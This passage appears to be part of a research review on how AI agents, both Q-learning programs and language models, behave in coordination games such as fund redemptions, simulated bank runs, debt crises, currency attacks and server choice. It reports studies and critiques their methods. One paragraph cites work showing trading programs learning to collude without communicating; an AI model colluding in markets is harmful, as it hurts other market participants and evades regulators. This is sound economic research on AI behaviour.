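| Private signals within 0.05 | More than the theory predicts | Close to the theory |

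### Why the learners abandon strong funds

Without default risk, the learners behave sensibly. Their switching point is 0.558, where redeeming and staying pay the same to an investor who expects each of the others to choose either option with equal probability. In the 100-share example, an investor following this rule would switch at a return of about 1.27. The learners probably settle on this rule because the others choose almost at random early in training.

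Default risk changes the result. At θ = 0.8 the fund succeeds four times out of five, and staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Even if the other 29 all leave, staying pays 1.05. The learners have no good reason to redeem, but they keep doing so until θ reaches about 0.85.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, a term Denrell and March coined in 2001 from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Suppose θ is 0.8, the others all stay, and a learner's entry for staying has reached the correct value of 1.6. Each default cuts the entry by a tenth, so five defaults in a row reduce it to about 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the learner now redeems. The chance of five defaults in any given five episodes is only 1 in 3,125, but each row of the table comes up thousands of times.

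After that, the entry for staying stops changing, because only staying can change it. A learner that overrates staying keeps staying and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates it redeems, receives the safe payoff of 1 and does not learn what staying would have earned. Exploration could correct this error, but by the end of training such a learner stays by chance in only about one episode in 300.

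Learners that leave also make staying less rewarding for those that remain. If 29 have left, a successful fund pays the last learner only 1.31, and that learner's entry for staying fluctuates around 1.05. One default is enough to push the entry below 1. This feedback cascade develops over thousands of training episodes, not within a single crisis.

Most of the excess redemption, however, looks like correlated withdrawal caused by the same bias in every learner, rather than feedback among them. In the draft, Anand and colleagues also trained a single learner that was the only investor able to leave a fund with default risk. It too redeemed over a much wider range of θ than it should, and it behaved more like 30 learners than like a single learner in a fund without default risk. Anyone who tests such programs can therefore detect the bias by testing one agent on its own.

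Further tests support the explanation. When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2, to below the level at which staying is always right. Giving less weight to each new payoff delayed the drift towards redeeming but did not remove its cause. In another test, all the investors could leave, and a fund that ran out of cash paid only those at the front of the queue. Redeeming was now risky, but a run left those who waited with nothing for certain, while those who redeemed might be paid. The switching point rose to about 0.95.

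More training of the same kind would not help. At θ = 0.8, the learners at first found that staying was best and nearly all stayed, but those that updated fastest later drifted back to redeeming. Anand and colleagues suspect that with enough episodes the learners would end up redeeming at every θ below 1. A constant rate of exploration should reduce the bias, but they consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. They do not test the cheaper remedy of letting learners use the returns that real funds publish. An investor that has left can still see how those who stayed did, so a program that used this information could correct its estimate without risking anything. The hot stove effect is therefore a danger for programs that learn only from their own payoffs, not for every trading algorithm.

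In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) show that trading programs can learn to collude profitably without communicating, in some cases because of a self-confirming bias in learning. In the fund game, a similar bias costs the learners money. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call this result a "lose-lose" equilibrium in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a short summary for the ECB.

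The bias also weakens the protection a fund gets from holding assets that are easier to sell. The theory predicts fewer runs on such a fund, and the language models' behavior closely matched this prediction. But learners that faced default risk and had precise signals redeemed at almost every θ, so the cost of selling early made little difference to them.

### Copies of one model that disagree

Default risk hardly affected the language models, because they calculated averages. For each value of θ in the middle range, the researchers extracted the tipping point from the models' written reasoning. The average of these tipping points was almost exactly correct. At θ = 0.55, for example, it was 13.6, and the correct value is 13.3.

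The investors disagreed about what the others would do. Anand and colleagues had another language model read each investor's reasoning and identify the assumption about the others that decided its choice, which they call its belief. At θ = 0.55, some investors expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, so they stayed. Others expected everyone to play safe, so they redeemed. Investors that thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem also redeemed, which was correct because that belief implies 14 or 15 departures. Another group formed no belief and redeemed because that option had the best worst case.

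Each of these approaches is defensible, and the prompt doesn't favour any of them. Even with the randomness setting at zero, separate calls to a model differ by tiny numerical amounts, which can determine the line of reasoning the model follows when several are almost equally likely. As θ rose through the middle range, more investors expected the others to stay, and redemptions fell.

This qualifies the expectation that copies of one model will act alike. Copies tend to give the same answer when a question has a correct answer, or when one answer is more obvious than the rest, as when they are asked for a favourite city. In the middle range of the fund game, the theory has two answers, and identical agents can split between them. A split can be better for the fund than a run, but nobody can say beforehand how many investors will leave.

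How widely investors split depends on the model and the setting. The draft tested two OpenAI models, 4o-mini and o3-mini. With c at 0.05, where the middle range is very narrow, o3-mini switched almost completely from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.51. With c at 0.35, the switch began at about 0.60 and redemptions did not settle near zero until about 0.85. Adding a brief recap of the previous round to the prompt made the 4o-mini investors switch gradually instead of sharply.

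The wording of the prompt also had an effect. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and asked R1 to choose between "Action A" and "Action B", more of the investors expected the others to cooperate and fewer redeemed. Anand and colleagues suggest that talk of money triggers caution that models learn from training on human feedback. That fits poorly with their finding that default risk made no difference, and with their December 2025 slides, which report that risk aversion played no role in the models' decisions. The effect has no good explanation yet, and it is a practical concern because every company writes its own prompts.

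The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on tipping points, which anyone can check against the formula. The model that sorted the beliefs was given a list of standard categories and instructed to use only three or four types of justification, which partly explains why the results look tidy. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how it reached its answer.

R1 could have been repeating solutions from its training data, although the researchers also argue that such varied beliefs rule this out. Textbooks and papers analyse games of this kind in several ways, and a model that had learned all of them could produce the same variety.

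### What private signals change

In the test with private signals, the prompt told each model its own signal and how large the errors could be. The disagreement over beliefs disappeared. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, all 30 investors assumed that the others would redeem if their signals fell below a threshold, worked out that threshold, and compared their own signal with it.

Private signals lead the models to use the same rule, though the ECB summary describes this as taking the same action. In this test, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals fell on different sides of the threshold. The formula predicts about 22 redemptions on average at this θ, so either the signals happened to be high or some models used a slightly lower threshold.

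A language model can treat a signal of 0.56 as evidence about θ and about what the others have seen, but a Q-learner only uses it to look up a row in its table. When the signal errors were tiny, the learners still switched close to the theoretical threshold, because nearly all of them looked up the same row or a neighbouring one. With larger errors, some learners received low signals and redeemed. This reduced what the others earned by staying, so their table entries for staying fell and more of them redeemed. Without default risk, this process stopped at a stable mixture of leavers and stayers, short of a full run.

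Private signals make the language models more predictable, but that is only sometimes safer. In the 100-share example, if the fund returns 1.5, the 60 investors who follow the threshold rule all stay, and the hundred investors receive 150 in total. If 30 of the 60 left, the total would be 112.5. If the fund instead returns 1.3, just below the threshold, all 60 leave and the total is 73. It would be 101.5 if half of them reasoned differently and stayed. A shared rule therefore raises the total payout for funds above the threshold but lowers it for sound funds below it.

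A shared rule can also make the change abrupt. With errors of at most 0.01, the theory predicts that all 30 investors stay at θ = 0.59 and all leave at 0.56. With errors of up to 0.05, redemptions build up over a range of 0.1 in θ, which gives a fund manager some warning.

This remedy would be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory because it depends on independent errors. Agents that run on the same model and read the same data feed are likely to misjudge a fund in the same direction. If they also know that they share a source, their estimates work like a public signal, and both outcomes become possible again. The prompt also helped, because it described the signals as papers on global games do, and some models recognised the problem by name. Anand and colleagues did not test private signals with their plain-language version of the prompt. They expect more disagreement among models that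 are not told how the signals work.

### Learners that attack a currency

Q-learners have also played a game in which the cautious choice protects the system. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had two of them decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a government was trying to hold fixed. In the baseline example, an attack costs 18 and a successful one pays about 50 on average. An attack normally succeeds only if both players attack, so the game again has strategic complementarity. If the players know the payoff, there is a middle range with two equilibria.

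Yang found that learners with no information about the payoff could still settle on attacking together. People seem to find this harder. In an experiment by Kim and Palfrey that Yang cites, people who knew the payoff coordinated on an attack only 12 per cent of the time. Learners with inaccurate private signals attacked more readily than people did but less readily than the theory predicts, so they passed up profits. With accurate signals, they sometimes attacked too readily and lost money at the margin.

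The reluctance to attack under poor information resembles the hot stove effect. In both games, limited exploration pushes learners towards the choice with a certain payoff. In the currency game that choice is to do nothing, which leaves the exchange rate intact, while in the fund game it is to redeem, which harms everyone who stays. Yang also found that learners attacked more often when they explored for longer or gave less weight to each new payoff. In the fund game, learners that gave less weight to each new payoff stayed invested for longer. A rule requiring more careful training would therefore reduce redemptions from the fund but increase attacks on the currency. Before setting such a rule, a regulator would need to know which choice gives the agent a certain payoff.

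The two studies agree more closely on the effect of accurate information. Yang recommends giving learners better private information because it makes them wait for a higher payoff before they attack. In the fund game, more precise signals brought learners closer to the theory's predictions, at least when there was no default risk.

In Yang's simulations, public information made attacks less likely, especially when the payoff was very uncertain, but it made the point at which learners began to attack vary more between simulations. Yang also gave learners a signal unrelated to the payoff, and they sometimes learned to coordinate on it. A shared signal can therefore set off a withdrawal among learners even if it contains no information about the service.

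### What thirty identical investors leave out

The fund game has few agents, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result. In the draft, Anand and colleagues report similar behaviour with 70 learners in a fund of 100 investors and twice as many episodes. A more serious limit is that all investors decide at once. No investor sees another leave and then reconsiders, so the experiment shows which outcome a population reaches but not a chain of departures in progress. The language models in the main study also decided only once, with no memory, and models that repeatedly played a simulated bank run behaved very differently.

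Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts, among other measures, to protect against sudden withdrawals by AI investors. A halt might help language models if reliable news arrived while it lasted. It would do little about the hot stove effect, because the bias is already in the learner's table and the learner would redeem as soon as the fund reopened. In their slides, they also ask whether a "kill switch" for AI agents would be sensible, but leave the question open.

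The study tested the learners and the language models in separate populations and leaves mixed populations for future work. A real fund could well have both among its investors, and the experiment's payoffs suggest that the mix would matter. In a fund with default risk at θ = 0.6, investors would receive 1.2 on average if everyone stayed, and the tipping point is 20 departures. If 21 of the 30 investors were learners with the bias towards redeeming, their departure would reduce the average payoff for waiting to 0.98. The other nine investors, all language models, would then be right to leave as well, if they could foresee what the learners would do.

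## Language-model agents in simulated bank runs and debt crises

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses a simulation called FRAIL (Financial Risk Assessment of Interdependent LLM Agents). It tracks the finances of a bank, a borrower or a crowdfunding campaign, and language models play the people who supply the money. Unlike the investors in the fund redemption game, who never saw one another leave, these models decide repeatedly and see finances that earlier departures have changed.

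When the agents could not make binding promises, they caused 77 per cent of the banks and 83 per cent of the borrowers to fail, though each bank and borrower could have paid everyone in full if the agents had stayed. Only 23 per cent of the crowdfunding campaigns failed. Banks and borrowers failed much less often when agents could commit to staying.

### A bank, a borrower and a crowdfunding campaign

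The bank has 15 depositors with about one unit of money each. It holds 1.125 units in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. A depositor who stays for all 12 rounds gets 1.114 per unit, and one who withdraws gets 1. The bank can pay out at most 3.75 units in a round. Any further requests lapse, and those depositors have to ask again.

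After each round, the program compares what the bank will own at maturity with what it will owe the remaining depositors. The bank starts with a margin of 1.46 units between the two. Once its cash is gone, for each unit it pays out it must sell 1.18 units of assets that would have been worth 1.33 at maturity. The payment cancels only 1.114 of debt, so the margin shrinks by about 0.22. The margin runs out when withdrawals pass 8.48 units, and the bank fails. With equal deposits, that happens when the ninth depositor withdraws, and the remaining six get about 0.82 each.

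A depositor that plans to stay to the end therefore gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.18 if it fails. Staying has the higher expected payoff if the chance of failure is below about 39 per cent. Depositors can also wait before deciding, because the limit on payouts prevents the bank from failing before round 3.

The borrower has a much smaller safety margin, since repaying any two of its eight creditors before round 4 makes it default. It owes each creditor one unit, and each claim grows by 2 per cent a round, to 1.149 after seven rounds. Two claims first fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose claim is due can demand repayment or roll over (extend the loan for one round and then decide again). The borrower has 0.2 units in cash, its assets pay nothing before round 4, and selling them early brings in only 70 per cent of their face value. If the first two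 creditors both demand repayment in round 1, they get 1.02 each, the borrower defaults, and the other six get about 0.80 each.

The crowdfunding campaign has 15 backers with one unit each and needs 14 units to launch. A pledge pays 1.15 after a launch but earns nothing before it, whereas money in the bank earns 3 per cent a round, so about five rounds of waiting would cancel the gain. If the founder has not launched the project by the end of round 9, the backers get their pledges back.

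Without commitments, the agents cannot communicate or see one another's individual choices. A depositor sees its own balance, the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits, and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. It then reports a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether it withdraws. Creditors and backers know how many rounds remain, but depositors are told only that the game lasts "a number of rounds".

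Fu and colleagues tested seven models. In each episode (one complete play of the game), the same model filled every role. They ran five episodes for each combination of model, setting and commitment rule, for a total of 420.

### Which models ran

| Model | Banks saved (of 5) | Borrowers saved (of 5) | Campaigns launched (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
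| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Four of the seven models lost every bank. DeepSeek's model lost no banks but lost every borrower. Claude Sonnet 5 saved the most borrowers, but it saved no banks and launched no campaigns. A supervisor who tested a model in one of these settings would learn little about how it behaves in the others.

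Five episodes is also a very small sample. By the 95 per cent intervals that Fu and colleagues report, a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. The overall bank failure rate depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and excluding DeepSeek's would raise it from 77 to 90 per cent.

DeepSeek's perfect record with banks calls for some caution. The program counts an unreadable answer as a zero chance of withdrawing, which favours the bank, and the paper doesn't report how many such answers each model gave. The researchers ran DeepSeek at low reasoning effort because at high effort its reasoning kept overrunning the length limit. But it clearly could give readable answers, since it redeemed often enough to lose every borrower. Its depositors also shared a bank only with copies of themselves. If hardly any copy withdraws, none has to decide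 what to do when many others are leaving.

The bank runs in FRAIL show signs of a feedback cascade. Depositors' average reported chance of withdrawing rose towards 53 per cent over the rounds. The interest offered stayed the same, while the bank's finances and the withdrawals that depositors could see changed. All depositors in FRAIL see the same totals, unlike those in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation in which social ties between depositors speed up a run.

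The debt crises are harder to classify. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 did so before their first assets matured. Two creditors can cause a default in round 1, before either has seen the other act, so some of these failures may have been correlated withdrawals with no chain of reactions. Fu and colleagues describe early exits as cascading in both settings, but they do not give the exact round in which each borrower failed.

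### Why crowdfunding is gentler

A campaign fails if two of its 15 backers hold out, while the bank can lose eight of its 15 depositors and still pay the rest in full. Most campaigns still launched, because a backer that hesitates destroys nothing. It keeps its money and earns interest, and pledges already in the pool stay there for the next round unless their owners take them back. Without commitments, the pool held only 6.3 units on average after round 1, but the campaigns that succeeded launched after an average of 3.4 rounds.

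Drawing each action from a reported probability also helps campaigns, because the chance of pledging accumulates over rounds. A backer that reports a 30 per cent chance of pledging every round has a 96 per cent chance of having pledged by round 9. In the same way, a depositor that reports a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing every round will almost certainly leave within 12 rounds, and it can't return.

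### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues then let agents promise to stay, using three sets of rules modelled on real financial agreements. The program sets an agent's chance of withdrawing to zero while its promise lasts, so the agent cannot break it. The program also certifies whatever agents disclose, which prevents them from lying about the total.

Under the paid design, the bank, borrower or founder is also a language model and can offer agents a bonus for staying. An agent that accepts must stay for the stated period. The bonus immediately counts as a debt of the bank or borrower, which pays only if it survives. Everyone sees the total promised in bonuses, and the agent making the offers can show chosen participants who else has accepted.

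The solicited design removes the bonus. The bank or borrower asks for the same promise, but a signatory can leave by giving one round's notice. Signatories see the total committed, and the bank or borrower decides whether to show it to anyone else. When a borrower makes the request, the arrangement is a standstill agreement, in which creditors temporarily hold off their demands so that a struggling debtor can recover.

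In the third design, depositors, creditors or backers form a coalition themselves. Joining locks in a member's money. Members see one another's positions, the total and any requests to leave, and a majority can vote to publish the total. Leaving a depositor coalition takes three rounds, during which other members can join the exit list, and a member that has left cannot rejoin. The researchers modelled this design on the clearing house, through which banks have sometimes acted jointly in a panic.

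The table gives successes out of 35 episodes, with a welfare score in brackets. The score is the sum of everyone's payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best.

| Design | Banks saved | Borrowers saved | Campaigns launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 (0.22) | 6 (0.17) | 27 (0.79) |
| Paid | 19 (0.51) | 18 (0.51) | 34 (0.82) |
| Solicited, unpaid | 25 (0.62) | 22 (0.63) | 30 (0.88) |
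| Coalition | 26 (0.74) | 20 (0.56) | 30 (0.92) |

All three designs helped on average, and the gains for banks and borrowers are too large to explain by chance. The ranking of the two unpaid designs is less certain, since they differ by only one bank and two borrowers. But when the researchers also ran four of the models with easier and harder finances, coalitions still had the highest welfare for banks and solicited agreements the highest for borrowers in both versions. One plausible reason solicited agreements work better for borrowers is that a borrower can approach the creditors whose claims fall due first, whereas a coalition protects it only if those creditors choose to join.

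Results differed widely between models. Coalitions saved every bank for five of the seven models, but they saved only one of five banks for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the founder could pay for pledges, Claude Sonnet 5 launched all five campaigns, but its welfare score was slightly lower than when it launched none, probably because late launches cost the backers too much interest.

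Binding agreements have helped language models in other games too. *CoopEval* (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. According to Fu and colleagues, contracts and mediation worked particularly well among capable models in these games. Their payoffs are fixed, while a promise in FRAIL changes the finances that later agents see.

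### Why early commitment might matter

Episodes succeeded 82 per cent of the time when agents committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within the first three rounds, and 37 per cent of the time when they committed 10 per cent or less. Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments build confidence because other agents treat a large committed total as a reason to stay.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference for the bank, even if confidence doesn't change. The bank fails only when withdrawals exceed 8.48 of its 15 units. If depositors have locked in at least 6.52 units, the bank survives even if everyone else withdraws, provided it owes no bonuses and nobody in the agreement gives notice. That threshold is about 43 per cent of the total, very close to the 45 per cent mark. In the coalition episodes, depositors committed an average of 6.35 units in round 1 alone, so many banks were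 nearly safe before confidence had time to spread.

The debt setting could separate the two explanations better. Most borrowers fail in round 4, before creditors whose claims first fall due in rounds 5 and 7 can demand repayment. Until then, promises from these later creditors can protect the borrower only by reassuring the creditors who can act. Comparing promises from early and late creditors would show how much reassurance matters, but the paper does not do this.

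Depositors' own estimates provide some direct evidence of confidence. Under the coalition design, depositors that had not joined put their chance of withdrawing at about 20 per cent, far below the level in the episodes without commitments. In a solicited agreement, one Claude depositor put its chance at 5 per cent, citing the committed total and the absence of withdrawals as signs of stability. But outsiders learn a coalition's total only if its members vote to publish it, so many may have stayed because they saw few withdrawals and a bank in good condition. Locking deposits produces both, even when nobody announces it.

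Early commitment is associated with success but has not been shown to cause it. Models that commit readily may also be less inclined to run, in which case they would have done better anyway. Episodes without commitments count as zero in the comparison, which widens the gap. When Fu and colleagues left these episodes out, the share of banks saved still rose from 58 per cent in the group with the least early commitment to 91 per cent in the group with the most. To test whether commitment causes the improvement, they could lock in a random number of depositors at the start and vary how many of them the other depositors know about.

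### What payment costs the payer

Paying agents to stay weakens the bank or borrower that makes the offer, because each bonus is a new debt. Suppose eight of the 15 depositors promise to stay and the other seven leave. If the eight stay without a bonus, the bank has a margin of 0.32 units and survives. If the bank promised each of them a bonus of 0.05 units, it owes another 0.40, which is more than its margin, and it fails. A bank that offers bonuses can therefore need more depositors to commit than a bank that offers none.

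The borrower has even less to spend, with an initial margin of 0.51 units. Promising 0.05 to each of its eight creditors would leave 0.11, less than the cost of a single repayment in round 1 (about 0.22). Offers in FRAIL were therefore sparing. Paid agreements covered 8.9 units of bank deposits on average, compared with 10.2 for solicited agreements and 11.9 for coalitions.

The bonus is also poorly suited to stopping withdrawals by an agent that thinks the bank might fail. It raises the reward for staying in a bank that survives, when staying was already the better choice, and pays nothing if the bank fails. A guarantee that paid after a failure would cover the loss the agent is trying to avoid, but a failed bank cannot fund one from its own assets.

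Across the three settings, the participants received the bonuses, and the bank, borrower or founder paying them gained almost nothing from the failures avoided. On a scale like the welfare score, participants' payoffs rose from 0.40 without commitments to 0.69 with paid ones, while the payers' payoffs stayed at about 0.35. The unpaid designs raised the payoffs of the bank, borrower or founder to between 0.62 and 0.67.

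Fu and colleagues conclude that "communication trumps compensation", but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The paid design is also the only one without an exit option, and it shares information differently, so agents may have avoided it for either reason. In both the easier and the harder versions of the bank, paid agreements produced higher welfare than solicited ones, though coalitions produced higher welfare than either. Testing the effect of payment alone would require two designs with the same exit and disclosure rules, one with a bonus and one without. The researchers list some related controls as future work, including giving agents equally up-to-date information with and without commitments.

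Every bank and borrower in the FRAIL tests can pay in full if the agents stay, so a promise to stay can only help the group. A real bank that was insolvent would have at least as much reason to ask for such promises, and customers who made them would be locking themselves into a loss. Before anyone recommends these agreements for real deposits, they should be tested in a setting where some banks are unsound and the agents have to work out which.

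### How far the design produces the runs

Fu and colleagues set the banks' finances near the point of failure so that the agents' decisions would determine the outcome. The failure rates therefore apply to fragile banks and don't predict how often ordinary banks would fail.

Drawing actions from probabilities makes the bank still easier to break. The prompt offers a choice between withdrawing the "full deposit" and keeping it, so each withdrawal is total. A depositor that reports a 10 per cent chance seems to be saying that it will probably stay. But if it reports this in each of 12 rounds, it leaves at some point with probability

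1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

On average, 10.8 of the 15 depositors leave, and the bank fails about nine times in ten. If each depositor's chance of withdrawing stayed at 5 per cent in each round, the bank would fail about one time in five. Even the reassured Claude depositor would have had a 46 per cent chance of leaving if it had repeated its 5 per cent answer in all 12 rounds. Depositors can't account for this cumulative risk because they don't know how many rounds there are. If they had to answer "stay" or "withdraw" instead of giving a probability, most of those who answered 5 or 10 per cent would presumably stay every time.

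The other depositors can also react to the random draws. They see that someone withdrew but not that the chance was only 5 per cent, and their prompt includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Experiments with people suggest that this kind of randomness makes runs more likely. In *Bank runs as coordination failures*, Garratt and Keister (2009) found that runs were rare when players knew how much money others would need to withdraw, and frequent when that amount was random. In *Bank Runs*, an earlier version of the study, Garratt reports that forcing some players to withdraw led to frequent runs even when the forced withdrawals were unlikely to make the bank fail.

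Comparing the easier and harder versions of the bank gives a rough check on how much the sampling explains. The last column below shows how often the bank would fail if all deposits were equal and every depositor always reported 10 per cent.

| Version | Withdrawals that break the bank | Banks that failed without commitments | Failures expected at a steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 3.7 of 15 units | 20 of 20 | nearly all |
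| Standard | 8.5 of 15 units | 19 of 20 | 90% |
| Easier | 11.5 of 15 units | 17 of 20 | 35% |

Steady, small withdrawal probabilities could explain most of the failures in the first two versions but not in the third. To break 85 per cent of the easier banks, depositors would need to report a probability of about 15 per cent in every round, or start lower and rise. The agents were therefore more inclined to withdraw than a habit of answering "10 per cent" would suggest, and a bank that can lose three-quarters of its deposits is not especially close to failure. This result is the best reason to take the runs seriously, but it comes from only four models and leaves out DeepSeek's and MiniMax's, which saved the most banks in the main test.

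Some results in these versions are also hard to explain. GPT-5.6 Terra's coalitions saved none of five banks with the standard finances but three of five with the harder ones. Joining a coalition may have been more attractive when the bank was visibly weak, or the difference may be due to chance.

Using one model in every role is a further limit, because it makes the depositors as alike as they can be, whereas real depositors would use several models. The standard bank survives if eight of its 15 depositors withdraw but fails if nine do, so seven that never withdrew would be enough to save it. The outcome in a mixed group depends on whether a model that keeps its deposits among its own copies would still do so when other models withdraw, which FRAIL has not tested.

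### Why the one-shot investors looked calmer

The language-model investors that Anand and colleagues tested never left a strong fund, but they disagreed over funds of middling strength. FRAIL's bank belongs with the middling funds because it survives if everyone stays and fails if everyone leaves. At θ = 0.55, the fund returned 1.10 if everyone stayed, close to the bank's 1.114.

The agents may have been equally cautious in both experiments, with the outcomes differing because FRAIL's depositors decide repeatedly. If each agent has a 20 per cent chance of leaving at each decision, about 6 of the 30 active investors redeem in the one-shot fund at θ = 0.55. That is well below the tipping point of about 13, so the fund survives and the game ends. Under the same assumption, 3 of the 15 depositors in FRAIL leave in the first round on average, and a fifth of the rest leave in each later round.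 By the end of round 4, withdrawals have reached nearly 9 units and the bank has failed.

The fund was also protected because 40 per cent of its investors could never redeem. FRAIL's bank is safe when about 43 per cent of deposits are locked in, so the fund started with nearly as much commitment as the agents in FRAIL had to arrange for themselves. The fund could also always pay investors who redeemed, whereas depositors' requests in FRAIL may lapse, which gives them a reason to withdraw before the others.

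Depositors in FRAIL also had different information from the fund's investors. They saw a report of recent withdrawals but had no payoff formula, so they had to work out from the bank's accounts how many withdrawals it could survive. Both prompts used financial language, which made redemptions more common in the fund game. FRAIL has no version with neutral wording, so the effect of this language on its bank runs is unknown.

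Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation. A DeepSeek model simulated the fund's investors, and a newer one was the calmest with FRAIL's banks, which might suggest something particular to that company's models, but the newer model lost every borrower. The settings also differed, since Anand and colleagues set randomness to zero and Fu and colleagues did not.

Testing the same models in FRAIL's bank, once with a single decision and once with 12, would show how much repeated decisions contribute to bank runs. A second comparison could ask the models for a direct choice instead of a probability, which Fu and colleagues list among the checks still to do. If most of the bank runs disappeared, it might be enough for real agents to decide less often and act only on a firm decision to leave. If the bank runs remained, binding commitments would be worth their drawbacks in more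 cases.

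## Language-model agents choosing between servers of limited capacity

When agents choose between servers of limited capacity, unlike in the fund and bank games, each departure leaves more room for the agents that stay. In experiments from 2026, groups of language models still left one server together and crowded the next, or all settled on one server while another stood idle. A simple remedy worked for some models but not others.

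### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the standard example, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know only past attendance. Any forecast that they all share and act on turns out to be wrong, because they all go if they expect a small crowd and all stay home if they expect a large one.

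Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Every week each agent acted on its most accurate rule so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although individual agents kept changing rules. If all the agents had the same rules, a case Arthur left to readers, they would all pick the same one because they all see the same record, so attendance would be either 0 or 100. With "the same as last week", it would alternate between the two.

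Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Past results help a player only if other players have not already acted on them. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes a "maladaptive phase", which occurs when there are many players with short memories. In this phase, the players' strategies cannot predict the next minority from past results.

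### Old load reports

A similar problem arises when computers share work between servers. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models a system in which each arriving job joins a queue based on a board showing how long every queue was at the last update. Joining the shortest queue works very well if the board is current, but on a busy system even a slightly outdated board can make this rule worse than choosing at random.

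Suppose there are 100 servers that each finish one job a second, 90 jobs arrive every second, and the board showing the servers' queues is updated every 5 seconds. If the board shows ten empty servers, all 450 jobs that arrive before the next update go to those ten. Each receives 45 jobs and can finish about 5 in that time, while the other 90 servers empty their queues. The next update shows those 90 empty and the first ten overloaded, so the new jobs all go to the 90. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket checkout.

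One remedy is for each job to look up only two random servers and join the one with the shorter listed queue. In the example, about 19 per cent of jobs would have an empty server in their pair, so each of the ten empty servers would receive about 9 jobs instead of 45. This rule beat the alternatives over a wide range of update intervals, though ignoring the board worked better when it was very old. Herding also nearly disappeared when each job saw a board of a random age, because jobs that arrived together saw different queues. Part of that gain came from jobs that happened to see a nearly current board.

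Mitzenmacher also tried letting each arriving job add itself to the listed queue, so that later jobs could see where earlier ones had gone. When updates were far apart, this worked better than choosing between two random servers, but it requires a shared board that every job can write to.

### Sixteen agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave language models a choice between two simulated servers, A and B. Each of sixteen copies of the same model had one job to complete within four rounds. In each round, every agent with an unfinished job chose to use A, use B or wait. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the rejected agents could try again. The agents could not communicate and were told to complete their own jobs.

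In the first test, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, both servers worked normally. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, and every agent saw how many requests each server had received and accepted in the previous round. All 12 groups of 16 agents behaved identically. In round 1, every agent chose A, which completed six jobs. The counts then showed that B had been idle, and all ten rejected agents moved there, where two succeeded. The remaining eight all went back to A, where six succeeded, and the last two jobs finished in round 4.

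The average job therefore took 2.25 rounds. If the agents had split between the servers, all 16 jobs could have finished in two rounds, with an average of 1.5. The shared counts made the agents leave A just before it had room for more of them. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the average fell to about 1.8 rounds.

### Finding a server that has recovered

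In the main experiment, A was out of service for two rounds and then recovered. The agents saw a capacity report that was two rounds old, so it was wrong about A in every round.

| Round | A's actual capacity | A's capacity in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |

B could process two jobs throughout, so a perfectly informed group could have completed all 16.

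Here the request counts helped, because if an agent succeeded at A in round 3, the others saw this in the counts in round 4, even though the capacity report still listed A's capacity as zero. In one version of the test, groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20 per cent of their deadlines with the counts and 74 per cent without them. Hiding shared information to prevent herding can therefore also keep agents from learning that a server has recovered.

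An agent still has to try A first. To study this step alone, the researchers' code sent every agent to B for the first two rounds, which left 12 unfinished jobs, and then let the models choose. A had recovered, but the report did not show it. Under the original instructions, or with an added reminder of the existing rules, Luna and Haiku never chose A in 1,152 decisions. If all 12 agents go to B, each has a one in six chance of success, so an agent would do better to try A alone if it thought the chance that A had recovered was greater than that. But the instructions did not mention that a server could recover.

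The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might be unavailable at first and later recover permanently. The effect depended on the layout of the report. With a compact layout, about 1 per cent of agents tried A. With a longer layout that gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed, 58 per cent of Luna's agents and 99 per cent of Haiku's tried A. Haiku's agents then crowded A, and in 11 of 12 groups none of them went to B.

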